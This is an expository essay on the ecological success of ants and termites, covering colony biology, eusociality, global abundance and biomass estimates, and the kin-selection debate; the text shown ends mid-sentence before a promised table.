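# The ecological success of ants and termites, and what it shows about coordination among many simple agents

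## Colonies, superorganisms and the meaning of ecological dominance

Ants and termites live in colonies, usually large families, of a few dozen to several million insects. They look similar, with wingless workers and a queen, but they are not closely related. Ants descend from wasps, while termites descend from cockroaches and have wood-eating cockroaches as their nearest living relatives. Colony life therefore evolved separately in the two groups, as did most of the traits they share, including workers that don't breed, soldiers and, in some species, underground fungus farms.

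Ants and termites are both very successful. Ants alone number in the quadrillions, though each has a very small brain. Does this success show that many simple animals, coordinated in the right way, can achieve what would otherwise take an intelligent one?

Ant brains have roughly 50,000 to 150,000 cells, depending on species and body size, according to Godfrey and Gronenberg in *Ant brains*. They grind up a brain in liquid, stain the cell nuclei, count the nuclei in a few small samples and scale up. Stolte (2021), in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*, reports an estimate of about 90,000 for a common desert harvester ant. The stain marks the nuclei of all brain cells, including those that are not neurons, so the number of neurons must be somewhat lower. The usual figure for a human brain is 86 billion neurons. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*,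 re-examined the data behind that figure, which came from four male brains, added a second study of five female brains, and concluded that the true average could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion. That uncertainty hardly matters for a comparison with ants, because a human brain has between 400,000 and two million times as many neurons as an ant brain has cells.

Ants have few brain cells even for insects, so unusual individual intelligence doesn't explain their success. In Godfrey and Gronenberg's comparison, a 1.3-milligram worker of the species *Dorymyrmex bicolor* has about 50,000 brain cells, while a fruit fly that weighs less than a tenth as much has about twice as many. *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) gives a higher count for the fly, about 199,000 neurons. Ant workers probably have fewer because they don't fly, and flight takes a lot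 of fast visual processing.

A million harvester ants together have about 90 billion brain cells, roughly as many as one human brain. But those cells are divided among a million ants that exchange only scents, touches and food, so it is unclear whether the total means anything.

### From one queen to a colony that reproduces

A typical ant colony starts with one young winged queen. She leaves the nest where she grew up, mates, and stores the sperm for the rest of her life. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism* (1911), the American entomologist William Morton Wheeler described how she then picks a site, sheds her wings and walls herself into a cavity in soil or wood. There she lays eggs and feeds the larvae on her saliva, living off her fat and her now useless wing muscles.

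That supply is small, so the first workers are few and undersized. They dig their way out and bring food back to the queen, who from then on does little except eat and lay eggs. Later broods produce bigger workers and, in species that have them, the first soldiers. Up to this point all the colony's growth has gone into workers, which normally cannot found new colonies. Finally the colony produces winged males and virgin queens, which fly off to mate with winged ants from other colonies, and the cycle begins again.

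In some species, a newly mated queen takes a shortcut to founding a colony by leaving with a band of workers and settling close by. Files of ants may connect the old nest and the new one for some time. Wheeler compared this process to budding in plants and simple animals.

In *Social isolation shortens lifespan through oxidative stress in ants*, Koto, Tamura and colleagues (2023) cite lifespans of over 20 years for queens of some ant species, about ten times those of workers. When a queen dies, her colony usually dwindles unless a fertile daughter replaces her.

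A king and a queen found a termite colony together. They shed their wings, dig in and both stay, whereas male ants die soon after mating. Termite workers can be of either sex, while ant workers are all female. Termites are also better at replacing lost parents. Wheeler noted that they can raise substitutes for both king and queen from reserve males and females. An ant worker may start laying eggs when the queen is gone, but she has normally never mated, so she cannot produce new workers.

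### Eusociality and caste

Biologists call this way of life eusociality, meaning "true" sociality. By the standard definition, members of a eusocial group care for the young together, adult generations overlap, and some members reproduce while others do so little or not at all. In *Discrete but variable structure of animal societies*, Rubenstein, Botero and Lacey (2016) credit the entomologist Suzanne Batra with coining the word, and Charles Michener and Edward O. Wilson with later expanding it.

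Batra coined the term "eusocial" in 1966 for certain ground-nesting bees in which a mother and her grown daughters share a burrow, and breeders and helpers do not differ physically. In 1971, Wilson extended it to ants and termites, whose queens and workers can look like different species. Boomsma and Gawne (2018), in *Superorganismality and caste differentiation as points of no return*, think this was a mistake, and they quote Batra's own complaint that the wider use defeated the purpose of her term.

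Researchers disagree about whether a eusocial species must have permanently sterile castes. In 1995 Bernard Crespi and Douglas Yanega argued for a version of that requirement, in which some individuals must become irreversibly different in behaviour before they reach maturity. Paul Sherman and colleagues argued the same year that helpers at a bird's nest and workers in an anthill lie on a continuum with no sharp dividing line. The naked mole-rat, a burrowing rodent with a single breeding female per colony, clearly counts as eusocial on Sherman's view, but its status is doubtful on Crespi and Yanega's because a helper may still become a breeder.

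Rubenstein and colleagues tested the continuum with data on 293 species of wasps, ants, birds and mammals. One of their measures was how far breeding is monopolized. If $b$ of the $n$ females in a group breed, the index is

$$\frac{1 - b/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

which gives 0 when every female breeds and 1 when only one does. A nest of 100 females with 5 breeders scores 0.96. Birds and mammals covered the whole range from 0 to 1. No wasp species scored below 0.65 and no ant species below 0.89. So insect societies do bunch at one end. But the index counts breeders and says nothing about why the others aren't breeding. A helper who might inherit the nest next spring scores the same as a worker whose body is built for a life without mating, and that difference is what the dispute is about.

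Boomsma and Gawne give the better argument for the strict definition. They say that once a lineage has evolved workers that are physically distinct and unmated for life, it never returns to the flexible arrangement, although some parasitic species lose their workers altogether. They find this irreversible change in ants, some bees and wasps, and the so-called higher termites. In many other termites a worker can still moult into a breeder, so the strict definition excludes them, while the three-part definition includes all termites.

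The term "caste" has a similar problem. In the broad sense it means a group of colony members specialized in body or behaviour, such as queens, workers or soldiers. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, objects that the word covers both the lasting physical difference between queen and worker and the temporary matter of which job a worker is doing. In about 276 of 326 ant genera, the workers are all much the same size. Workers also change jobs as conditions change. Permanent specialization among workers is therefore a poor general explanation of how ant colonies function, even though the split between queen and worker is nearly universal.

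### The colony as an organism

A colony grows from a founder, only a few of its members breed, and it eventually produces offspring colonies. An animal's body does something similar with cells. The German biologist August Weismann, who distinguished the germ line (the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm) from the soma (the rest of the body), made this comparison in 1893. He wrote that in ants "the state is selected, not the single individuals".

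Wheeler went further and declared the colony "a true organism and not merely the analogue of the person". "Person" was his term for a single many-celled individual, and he defined an organism as a coordinated system of activities for feeding, reproducing and protecting itself. On this view, the queen and the winged ants are the colony's germ line, and the workers and soldiers are its soma. The colony can even regenerate in a sense, because a queen with enough fat left will raise new workers if all of them are removed from a young colony.

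Wheeler thought that nothing commanded the colony. The queen lays eggs but gives no orders, and he called the arrangement "a kind of communistic anarchy". He dismissed appeals to a mysterious guiding force, such as the "spirit of the hive" of the Belgian poet Maurice Maeterlinck. He considered it an open problem how the parts cooperate, and thought it easier to study in a colony than in a body because a colony's parts move about in plain view.

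Wheeler was using the word "superorganism" by 1928. By 1967 Wilson doubted that it would survive except as a metaphor. *The Superorganism Revisited* (Wenseleers 2009) recounts how biologists then found that workers often manipulate reproduction in their own favour and at the colony's expense. In 1989 the geneticist Ross Crozier wrote that the colony "dissolves into a welter of conflicting cooperative and competitive activities". That same year, however, other biologists were arguing for the idea's return, and in 2009 Bert Hölldobler and Wilson published a book titled *The Superorganism*.

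The superorganism concept that biologists revived differed somewhat from the one they had abandoned. Hölldobler and Wilson give the word a broad sense, which covers any eusocial colony, and a strict sense, which covers only advanced colonies whose members compete little or not at all over who breeds. Wilson preferred to use the word from the origin of eusociality onward, while Hölldobler reserved it for a stage beyond the point of no return. Boomsma and Gawne argue that nobody ever refuted Wheeler's version, which required physically distinct castes. Biologists discarded it along with a vaguer doctrine of harmony at every level of nature.

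Some of the claim is literally true, or at least testable. Colonies reproduce, and they differ from one another. *Harvester Ant Colony Variation in Foraging Activity and Response to Humidity* (2013) explains that if a colony's collective behaviour is heritable and affects how many offspring colonies it leaves, selection can act on that behaviour. Gordon reports that the way harvester ant colonies regulate their foraging appears to pass from parent colony to offspring colony. For *Emergent collective behavior evolves more rapidly than individual behavior* (2024), researchers filmed whole colonies and lone workers from 22 ant species, and found that group behaviour had evolved faster than the behaviour of single ants. This shows that colony traits evolve, but not that selection among colonies drove the change, since traits can also drift.

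A worker ant with food and water can live alone for a while. Koto and colleagues kept carpenter ant workers either singly or in groups, and the lone ants moved about more, spent less time in the nest and died sooner. They also built up damaging oxygen compounds in their fat tissue. The antioxidant melatonin protected them from the early death, so part of what kills them is a treatable kind of stress. But a lone worker cannot start a new colony, so she does depend on others in the reproductive sense, which is the sense that matters for evolution.

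In other respects the colony is an organism only by analogy. The cells of a body are normally copies of one genome, whereas nestmates are relatives whose genetic interests differ. Workers in many species eat eggs that other workers have laid. Wenseleers regards the suppression of such conflicts as a key requirement for calling a colony a unit. Boomsma and Gawne disagree, arguing that harmony cannot define such a unit because conflict persists even in colonies well past the point of no return. Their disagreement is partly about terminology, but conflict over breeding takes up time and eggs whatever one calls the colony, so the comparison with a body makes colonies look more harmonious than they are. Ants also switch jobs all the time, whereas a nerve cell does not turn into a liver cell when the liver needs more cells.

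### Five meanings of dominance

People who call ants or termites "dominant" may mean any of five things.

1. Number of individuals. Ants outnumber people by something like two million to one.
2. Biomass, the total mass of living material. The world's ants together outweigh all wild birds and wild mammals.
3. Geographic range. Ants live on every continent except Antarctica.
4. The ability to exclude competitors. The Argentine ant, a South American species that spread with human trade, has displaced most of the native ants from the parts of coastal California it occupies.
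5. Control over what happens to other species. Amazon ants of the genus *Polyergus* carry off the young of other ants, which grow up to dig the raiders' nest, raise their brood and feed them mouth to mouth.

A species can be dominant by one measure, such as number, biomass or control over other species, without being dominant by the others. Ants vastly outnumber humans, but humans have several times their total biomass. Amazon ants control the lives of their captives about as completely as one animal can control another's, but they have to stay rarer than the species they raid. They also depend on their captives for food, which Wheeler observed they can take only from the captives' mouths.

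The senses of dominance also differ in how much they could show about intelligence. Number, biomass and range can all come from being small, breeding fast and eating something plentiful. Bacteria outweigh all the animals on Earth, but nobody treats that as evidence of intelligence. Driving out a rival or controlling another species is more informative, because the insects have to beat or manage an opponent that responds. Even then, it takes further evidence to show that they succeeded through coordination rather than a better sting or the lack of natural enemies in a new country.

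## How many ants and termites there are and where they live

The most careful estimate so far is that there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 20 million billion ($2 \times 10^{16}$). Together they weigh about a fifth as much as all the people on Earth, and the world's termites probably weigh about four times as much as its ants. Biologists got these figures by scaling up small samples to the whole planet, so the figures could easily be off by a factor of two or three.

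### Early guesses

Older estimates of the number of ants start with a figure for all the insects in the world and multiply it by the percentage assumed to be ants. *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance* (Fayle and Klimes, 2022) traces the history of these estimates. The first published figure, $10^{15}$ ants, appeared in 1983 in a children's book, *Joan Embery's Collection of Amazing Animal Facts*, which cited unnamed scientists and gave no calculation.

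Most later figures go back to C. B. Williams, who in 1960 put the number of insects at $10^{18}$. He applied insect densities from southeastern England to all the land on Earth. He called this a "questionable occupation" and thought the answer was probably accurate only to within two orders of magnitude. In 1994 Hölldobler and Wilson assumed that one insect in a hundred is an ant, which gives $10^{16}$ ants. If one in ten is an ant, the total is $10^{17}$, the figure Fayle and Klimes attribute to the pair's 2009 book. In *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth* (2022), Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues report instead that Hölldobler and Wilson later lowered their estimate to between $10^{15}$ and $10^{16}$.

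On either reading, the ant share was a guess, and the method assumed that this share is the same everywhere. A 2020 estimate by Tuma and colleagues shows how large an error that assumption can cause. They multiplied a global figure for arthropods (insects, spiders, mites and their relatives) by an ant share from just two studies, both in Southeast Asian lowland rainforests that are unusually rich in ants. They got about 70 megatons (70 million metric tons) of carbon, more than the figure for humanity.

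### Counting up from the leaf litter

Schultheiss and colleagues started from counts of ants caught in the field. They searched the literature, including work in Chinese and other languages, for studies that used standard methods and reported both the number of ants and the sampling effort. They found 489 studies, 465 of ants on the ground and 24 of ants in trees.

All the ground studies used leaf-litter sampling, pitfall traps, or both. In leaf-litter sampling, researchers gather all the fallen leaves from a measured patch and extract 90 to 98% of the ants in them. A pitfall trap is a cup sunk into the soil that passing ants fall into. Its catch depends on how much the ants move around as well as how many there are, so nobody can convert it into ants per square metre. Schultheiss and colleagues therefore used just the litter samples for the global total. Those samples cover only about 26,800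 square metres worldwide.

They sorted the samples by biome, a broad type of environment such as tropical savanna or temperate forest. For each biome, they calculated the average number of ants per square metre, giving larger samples more weight, and multiplied it by the biome's area. The biomes' totals added up to about 3 quadrillion ants on the ground.

For trees they relied on fogging, in which researchers blow insecticide into the canopy and collect whatever falls. That added roughly 1.4 quadrillion. But litter sampling and fogging both catch almost nothing except foragers, and most of an ant colony stays in the nest. From published data on colonies, Schultheiss and colleagues took foragers to be 22% of the workers, so they divided by 0.22:

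$$\frac{(3.0 + 1.4) \times 10^{15}}{0.22} = 20 \times 10^{15}$$

This division affects the total more than any other step in the calculation. Nearly four-fifths of the 20 quadrillion are ants that nobody caught. If the true share of foragers were 11% rather than 22%, the total would double. The published error of plus or minus 5 quadrillion reflects the scatter among samples and doesn't allow for a mistake in that share. Schultheiss and colleagues regard their total as a minimum, partly because they assumed that all foragers are out of the nest at once, which is very unlikely.

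Across 534 ant species, workers have an average dry weight of 1.24 milligrams, with a range of 0.004 to 57 milligrams. About half of an insect's dry mass is carbon, so an average ant contains about 0.62 milligrams of carbon, and 20 quadrillion ants contain about 12 megatons, give or take 3.

There are 2.5 million ants for each of the world's 8 billion people. Each person's share would weigh about 3 kilograms dried, or 10 kilograms alive.

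Fayle and Klimes expect the estimate to rise as data improve. It leaves out ants that live entirely underground, as well as eggs, larvae and queens, and it has no data from the northern conifer forests. The canopy figure looks especially weak. At one site in Borneo, researchers who fogged from the ground found about 40 ants per square metre, while a team that fogged every layer of the canopy found 806. A survey of soil and litter in tropical forests found about 1,000 ants per square metre. Schultheiss and colleagues' figure for these forests was 28 to 58, and correcting for ants in the nest still raises it to only about 130 to 260.

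The total could be too high because ant researchers probably prefer to work in undisturbed places, and people have altered more than half of the world's ice-free land. If farms and cities hold fewer ants than the sampled forests, multiplying the forest density by the area of the whole biome overcounts them. Still, the possible undercounts look larger to me than this overcount.

### A second count, and the termites

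In *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods* (2023), Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues used about 7,000 measurements from some 500 sites to estimate the number and mass of all land arthropods. They estimated that there are 50 quadrillion ants that don't live in trees (range 10 to 90 quadrillion), with a total dry mass of 25 megatons (range 10 to 50).

Comparing the two studies requires excluding tree ants from the earlier one and using dry mass for both. Schultheiss and colleagues' estimate is then about 14 quadrillion ants weighing 17 megatons. The later study's count is nearly four times as high, but its mass is only about one and a half times as high.

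Rosenberg and colleagues estimated many more ants than Schultheiss and colleagues but only modestly more total mass, because their average ant is lighter. Schultheiss and colleagues averaged over a list of species, which counts a rare, large species as much as a common, tiny one, and got 1.24 milligrams. Rosenberg and colleagues used studies that had weighed and counted whole ant communities, and got 0.84 milligrams. Their global totals imply even less, about 0.5 milligrams per ant, because they estimated number and mass separately and many sites supplied only one of the two.

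The two studies don't really conflict, because the ranges are so wide. Schultheiss and colleagues' method gives 10 to 60 quadrillion ants and 5 to 74 megatons of dry mass under different assumptions.

Termites outweigh ants in total. Rosenberg and colleagues estimate their dry mass at about 100 megatons (range 50 to 170), or around 40% of the mass of all arthropods in soil and litter. Termite densities differ a lot between continents, and when the team allowed for this, the estimate fell by 20%. Ito (2023), in *Global termite methane emissions have been affected by climate and land-use changes*, got 122 megatons from assumed termite densities and a model of plant growth. Ito says this agrees closely with the earlier work, but his comparison applies the 40% to all land arthropods, not just those in soil and litter. His figure is still well within Rosenberg's range. *Rethinking Termite Methane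 Emissions*, published in 2026, still uses 100 megatons.

An estimate of the number of termites is harder to find, but Rosenberg and colleagues' totals set an upper limit. They put soil arthropods other than mites and springtails, a group that includes both termites and ants, at less than about 500 quadrillion.

### Do ants weigh as much as people?

Many popular books and articles repeat the claim that all the ants in the world weigh as much as all the people. Hölldobler said in an interview for Ask A Biologist, an educational site at Arizona State University, that ants together have almost the same mass as humans.

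Ants probably weigh less than humanity. Humans contain about 60 megatons of carbon, and the estimated 12 megatons in ants is one-fifth of that. The highest of Schultheiss and colleagues' alternative figures, 74 megatons of dry mass or 37 megatons of carbon, would bring ants to about 60% of human mass. *How many ants live in the world?* (2022), a report by the Biology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences on Fayle and Klimes' work, gives 50 megatons of carbon as the top of the range, which is also below the human total. Undiscovered ants underground and in the treetops could narrow the gap, but closing it would require about four times as many of them as all the ants in the current estimate.

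Ants may have outweighed people in 1850. According to the Weizmann Institute of Science, human biomass has grown by about 700% since then, so it was only 7 or 8 megatons of carbon at the time. Ants weighed more than that if they were as common then as they are now.

Termites contain about 50 megatons of carbon, which is close to the human total. Ants and termites together contain about 62 megatons, which matches it almost exactly, but the ranges on these estimates are so wide that the match is partly luck.

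### Mites, mammals and livestock

Biologists report biomass as fresh mass, dry mass or carbon, and confusing these measures can produce errors of up to sevenfold. Fresh mass is the weight of the living animal, which is about 70% water. Dry mass excludes the water, and about half of it is carbon. The table gives all biomass as carbon.

| Group | Megatons of carbon | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
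| All ants | 12 | 9–15 | Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Ants outside trees | 12.5 | 5–25 | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Termites | 50 | 25–85 | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| All land arthropods | 150 | 50–250 | Rosenberg and colleagues |
| Humans | 60 | | Earlier estimate, used by Schultheiss and colleagues |
| Wild mammals, land and sea | 9 | | Weizmann Institute of Science, converted from fresh mass |

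Humans and their livestock weigh about as much as all land arthropods combined. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (Greenspoon et al., 2025) estimates the fresh mass of people and domesticated mammals at about 1,100 megatons, which is about 165 megatons of carbon. Milo (2025) calculated that human walking alone accounts for about six times as much biomass movement as all wild birds, land arthropods and wild land mammals combined.

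Ants outweigh wild mammals partly because people have got rid of so many of the mammals. Greenspoon and colleagues estimate that wild mammals had a fresh mass of about 200 megatons in the 1850s. Wild mammals now total about 60 megatons, much of it whales and other sea mammals, while ants total roughly 80. An earlier Weizmann Institute census found only about 20 megatons of wild mammals on land.

Mites outnumber ants in the soil by more than a hundred to one. Mites and springtails, the latter being tiny wingless relatives of insects, together make up more than 95% of the roughly $10^{19}$ arthropods that live there. But ants, mites and springtails each make up around 10% of soil arthropod mass.

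Comparing ants with humans also means comparing thousands of species with one. Biologists have named more than 15,700 species and subspecies of ants, and perhaps as many remain undescribed. If the ants' 12 megatons of carbon were divided evenly among the named ones, each would have less than 800 tons. Humanity has over 70,000 times as much. Ant species differ greatly in total mass, but the average gives some idea of how little most species weigh in total.

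Schultheiss and colleagues calculated that ants make up 1.2% of land arthropod species but at least 6% of land arthropod biomass. The 1.2% may be too high. Brown (2026), in *Earth is home to 20 million insect species*, reports a new estimate of up to 20 million insect species, more than triple the usual 6 million. Unless a great many of the additional species are ants, the new estimate would lower ants' share of species and make their share of biomass more striking.

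### Where they live

Ants live in every land biome outside the polar regions, but they are most abundant in the tropics. Tropical moist forests and tropical savannas cover about 38% of the land that ants inhabit and hold 61% of the ants on the ground. Litter in tropical and subtropical forests and grasslands has about twice as many ants per square metre as litter in temperate ones. Earthworms, by contrast, are densest in temperate regions, and nematodes, which are tiny roundworms, are densest in the subarctic.

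Arid shrubland had some of the lowest ant densities in litter samples but some of the highest catches in pitfall traps, probably because ants on open ground move around more and run into more traps. A desert can therefore seem full of ants to someone walking through it even if it has fewer per square metre than a forest. City parks and other urban green spaces had the lowest trap catches, about one-sixth of those in savannas.

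Cold limits termites more strictly. Ito used a temperature threshold to estimate that termites could live on about 93 million square kilometres, or a little over 60% of the world's land, and that farming cuts this to about 80 million. Large parts of northern Eurasia and North America have no termites. In tropical forests, termites dominate the soil arthropods. Soil arthropods as a whole reach about 3 grams of dry mass per square metre in these forests, compared with 0.1 gram in deserts. They are most numerous in the northern conifer forests, at around 200,000 per square metre, but nearly all are mites and springtails.

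The balance between ants and termites in a particular place can differ greatly from the global totals. King, Warren and Bradford (2013), in *Social Insects Dominate Eastern US Temperate Hardwood Forest Macroinvertebrate Communities*, sampled leaf litter and dead wood in forests from Florida to Connecticut. Termites outweigh ants worldwide, but in these forests ants weighed at least five times as much as termites, and in Florida nearly 500 times as much. The Connecticut forest had no termites. The Florida ants also outweighed all the other invertebrates in the samples by more than ten to one.

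Large parts of the world have hardly any usable samples, including Central Africa, which has a great variety of ants, and most of Central Asia. Researchers in Europe and Australia have mostly set pitfall traps, which can't be used to measure density. Termite data are generally sparse. Rosenberg and colleagues also warn that scientists tend to sample in rich countries and in the seasons when arthropods are plentiful.

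### Are their numbers changing?

Nobody has repeated a global ant census, so the worldwide trend is unknown. The best recent evidence comes from Fiji, which has 88 ant species found nowhere else, according to Mongabay's *Novel DNA research shows massive native ant decline over hundreds of years* (2026). Liu, Sarnat and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic signatures indicate biodiversity loss in an endemic island ant fauna*, reconstructed past population sizes from the DNA of collected ants, which is possible because a shrinking population loses genetic variety. They found that 79% of the species native only to Fiji are in decline. The decline began after people arrived about 3,000 years ago and sped up in the last 300. Species that reached the islands recently are spreading, so the result doesn't show whether Fiji has fewer ants overall.

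The only estimate of how termite mass has changed comes from a model. Ito estimated that termites' total dry mass has risen by 31 megatons since 1901, because extra carbon dioxide makes plants grow faster, giving termites more to eat. When he left that effect out of the model, termite mass fell because land was cleared for crops. The direction of the estimated trend depends on an assumption about plant growth that no termite survey has checked.

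Studies of insects in general don't settle the matter either. *Arthropod species loss underpins biomass declines* reports that arthropod biomass fell by about 5.1% a year in one German research programme and by 0.5% a year in another. *Systematic Continental Scale Monitoring by Weather Surveillance Radar Shows Fewer Insects* found no net change in the number of insects in the air over the United States. Weather radar can't detect ants on the ground, and worker ants never fly.

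## How sterile workers evolved

Nearly all the ants in those counts are workers, and most of them will never have offspring. Traits spread by natural selection when the animals that have them leave more offspring, so Charles Darwin had to explain how sterile workers could evolve. In *The Origin of Species* he wrote that the difficulty had at first seemed "insuperable, and actually fatal to my whole theory". He also had to explain how these workers could evolve features that their parents lack, such as a soldier's huge jaws.

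Darwin explained sterile workers by proposing that selection can act on the family. He compared the worker to a well-flavoured vegetable. Cooking the vegetable destroys it, but a gardener can sow seed from the same stock and get the same flavour again. Fertile ants can likewise carry a tendency to produce sterile workers, and the tendency spreads if those workers help the colony raise more queens and males. Darwin knew nothing about genes, so he couldn't calculate how much help, given to which relatives, would make up for having no offspring.

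### Hamilton's rule

The British biologist W. D. Hamilton did that calculation in 1964. An animal that helps a relative may lose some offspring of its own, but the relative may carry the same gene for helping. The gene spreads if

$$rb > c$$

where $c$ is the number of offspring the helper loses, $b$ is the number the relative gains, and $r$ is their relatedness, or how much likelier than chance they are to share a gene by descent. In most animals $r$ is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins.

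Suppose an animal gives up one offspring so that a relative can have four more. If the relative is a full sibling, $rb$ is 2, which is more than the cost of 1, so the gene spreads. If the relative is a first cousin, $rb$ is 0.5, so the gene dies out. Biologists call this process kin selection. An animal's inclusive fitness is its total effect on its own reproduction and that of its relatives, with each relative weighted by $r$.

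A worker helps her mother produce siblings instead of producing offspring herself. Both siblings and offspring carry some of her genes, so she passes on more copies by staying to help if the number of siblings she adds, multiplied by her relatedness to them, is greater than the number of offspring she gives up, multiplied by her relatedness to those.

### Sisters, brothers and termites

Hamilton noticed that ants, bees and wasps have an unusual way of determining sex, known as haplodiploidy. Fertilized eggs become females and unfertilized eggs become males. A male has only one set of chromosomes, so all his sperm are genetically identical. Two full sisters share all the genes they got from their father and, on average, half of those they got from their mother:

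$$r = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{3}{4}$$

A female's relatedness to her own daughter is only 1/2, so raising a sister instead appears to pass on more of her genes. This seemed to explain why nearly all the eusocial lineages known in the 1960s were ants, bees or wasps.

But a colony raises brothers too. A brother has no father, so he shares only maternal genes with a worker, and her relatedness to him is 1/4. If she raises equal numbers of sisters and brothers, her average relatedness to them is 1/2, the same as to her own offspring. Workers could do better by raising mostly sisters. If every colony did that, though, males would become scarce and each brother would father more young, which would cancel the gain.

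| Relative | Ant worker, queen mated with one male | Ant worker, queen mated with two males | Termite worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own son or daughter | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Sister | 3/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Brother | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Sister's son | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The figures assume no inbreeding and, where there are two fathers, that each fathers half of the daughters.

Termites never fitted the haplodiploidy explanation, because both sexes have two sets of chromosomes. Biologists later found eusocial beetles, shrimps and mole-rats that aren't haplodiploid either, and by the 1990s the statistical link between haplodiploidy and eusociality had disappeared. Haplodiploidy is also common among animals that never became eusocial. *The evolution of eusociality* (Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, 2010) cites about 70,000 haplodiploid species of parasitoid wasps and related groups, none of them eusocial.

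### The monogamy hypothesis

In 2007 Jacobus Boomsma proposed an explanation that covers both ants and termites. If a mother mates with only one male in her life, her offspring are on average as closely related to their siblings as to their own young, with or without haplodiploidy. A daughter then gains by staying if she adds even slightly more siblings than the offspring she gives up. If the mother has mated with two males, average relatedness to siblings falls to 3/8, and a helper must add more than four siblings for every three offspring she gives up.

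Ant queens can meet this condition because they don't mate again after founding a colony, and termite queens because they usually keep one king for life.

William Hughes and colleagues tested the idea in *Ancestral monogamy shows kin selection is key to the evolution of eusociality* (2008). They used the mating habits of living ants, bees and wasps to infer those of their ancestors. They studied eight lineages in which eusociality had evolved independently, and in all eight the ancestral females had mated with a single male. Queens with many mates, such as those of honeybees, came later. This is good evidence that high relatedness was present at the start, but weaker evidence that high relatedness was necessary, because single mating may have been common among the solitary ancestors.

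In some lineages, queens later began mating with more males. Relatedness within their colonies fell, but nobody has recorded a matching rise in conflict. Nonacs (2019), in *Hamilton's rule is essential but insufficient for understanding monogamy's role*, asks why Hamilton's rule should apply when cooperation increases but not when relatedness drops. One possible answer is that these lineages had already passed Boomsma and Gawne's point of no return, so their workers could no longer mate. Nonacs replies that sterile workers still have working genes for reproduction, so mutations that restore fertility ought to be possible. Having several fathers also benefits a colony. For example, genetically varied honeybee colonies resist disease better.

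### The challenge of 2010

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson wanted biologists to give up inclusive fitness. They argued that the method works only under narrow conditions, such as when selection is weak and animals interact in pairs, with effects that add up. But many jobs in an insect colony need several workers at once. If three ants can move a seed that two can't, there is no fixed benefit to assign to each ant. Nowak and his colleagues also argued that where the method does work, it gives the same answer as ordinary models of natural selection, so it adds nothing.

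They also proposed a different history, in which the important factor was a nest that took a lot of work to build, was easy to defend and was close to food. Some solitary bees divide the work of digging, guarding and foraging when experimenters force them to share a nest, so a mutation that kept daughters at home could have quickly produced a working group. In this account, close kinship inside colonies resulted from eusociality rather than causing it.

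The reply, *Inclusive fitness theory and eusociality* (Abbot, Abe and colleagues, 2011), had 137 signatories. They said that the narrow conditions apply only to particular models, and that the general theory just divides natural selection into effects on an animal's own reproduction and effects on its relatives. They cited research on how parents and colonies divide investment between males and females. Inclusive fitness models had explained up to 96% of the variation between species in that research, compared with an average of 5.4% across studies in ecology and evolution. This compares a best result with an average, but even the models' best result within a species, 66% of the variation, is hard to reconcile with the charge that the theory has achieved little.

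Liao, Rong and Queller (2015), in *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, altered Nowak and colleagues' model. In the version they started from, daughters were genetic copies of their mother and either stayed with her or left to breed, so the model couldn't show what happens when relatedness is low. Liao and colleagues let some daughters move to a random nest before deciding whether to help. When relatedness was zero, helping did not evolve even if helpers multiplied the queen's birth rate by 1,000.

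They then let the mother's genes, instead of the daughters', determine whether daughters became workers. Eusociality evolved much more easily, and low relatedness now made it easier still, because a queen loses little by turning another female's daughters into workers. Mothers and daughters are in conflict when mothers gain from the daughters' help but the daughters don't. Nowak and colleagues had described workers as robots built by the queen, which does not allow for this conflict.

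The original paper had also concluded that eusociality is very hard to evolve. In its main example, helpers had to raise the queen's birth rate eightfold. But that example assumed that workers provide no benefit until there are at least two of them. When Liao and colleagues let a single worker provide half the benefit of two, a threefold increase was enough.

In *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* (2015), Nowak and Allen accused Queller, Rong and Liao of distorting the 2010 paper and modelling situations that have no bearing on how eusociality evolved. Queller, Rong and Liao replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* (2015) that their opponents had softened their position and now accepted that relatedness matters, while holding that other factors decide which species become eusocial where relatedness is uniformly high. They added that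 this has always followed from Hamilton's rule, which also includes $b$ and $c$.

Liao and colleagues argue convincingly that relatedness matters when daughters decide for themselves whether to stay. But Nowak and colleagues are right that relatedness explains little about which species became eusocial, because so many species with closely related family members never did. Measurements in nature also fit poorly with a simple version of kin selection. Nonacs cites studies of bees and wasps in which daughters who stayed passed on fewer genes, even counting those passed on through relatives, than they could have expected to by leaving to breed.

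A daughter may stay and help at her mother's nest because she has a chance of inheriting it. In a model by Nonacs, helping usually spread faster when females had several mates. A nearly identical model by Lutz Fromhage and Hanna Kokko gave the opposite result. The results differed because in Nonacs's model a surviving helper replaced the mother when she died, whereas in the other model the whole group died with her. Changing that assumption in either model reproduced the other's result.

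### Selection within and between groups

Wilson and others preferred to explain workers by multilevel selection, which divides natural selection into selection within groups and selection between groups. *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution* (Kramer and Meunier, 2016) gives an example with the same losses and gains in offspring as above. Animals live in pairs, and each animal has 3 offspring by default. An altruist gives up 1 offspring so that its partner has 4 more.

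In a mixed pair, the altruist has 2 offspring and its selfish partner has 7. But two altruists have 12 offspring between them, a mixed pair has 9 and two selfish animals have 6, so pairs with more altruists do better. Whether this advantage outweighs the altruist's disadvantage within mixed pairs depends on how often altruists meet each other.

An equation by the American George Price adds the two effects together:

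$$\bar{w}\,\Delta p = \operatorname{Cov}(w_k, p_k) + \operatorname{E}(w_k\,\Delta p_k)$$

Here $p$ is the share of altruists in the population, $\Delta p$ is its change in one generation and $\bar{w}$ is the average number of offspring. For each pair $k$, $p_k$ is the share of altruists and $w_k$ is the average number of offspring per member. The covariance measures how much better pairs with more altruists do, and the last term is the average loss of altruists within pairs. Suppose half the population are altruists. The results for random pairs and for pairs as closely related as full siblings are:

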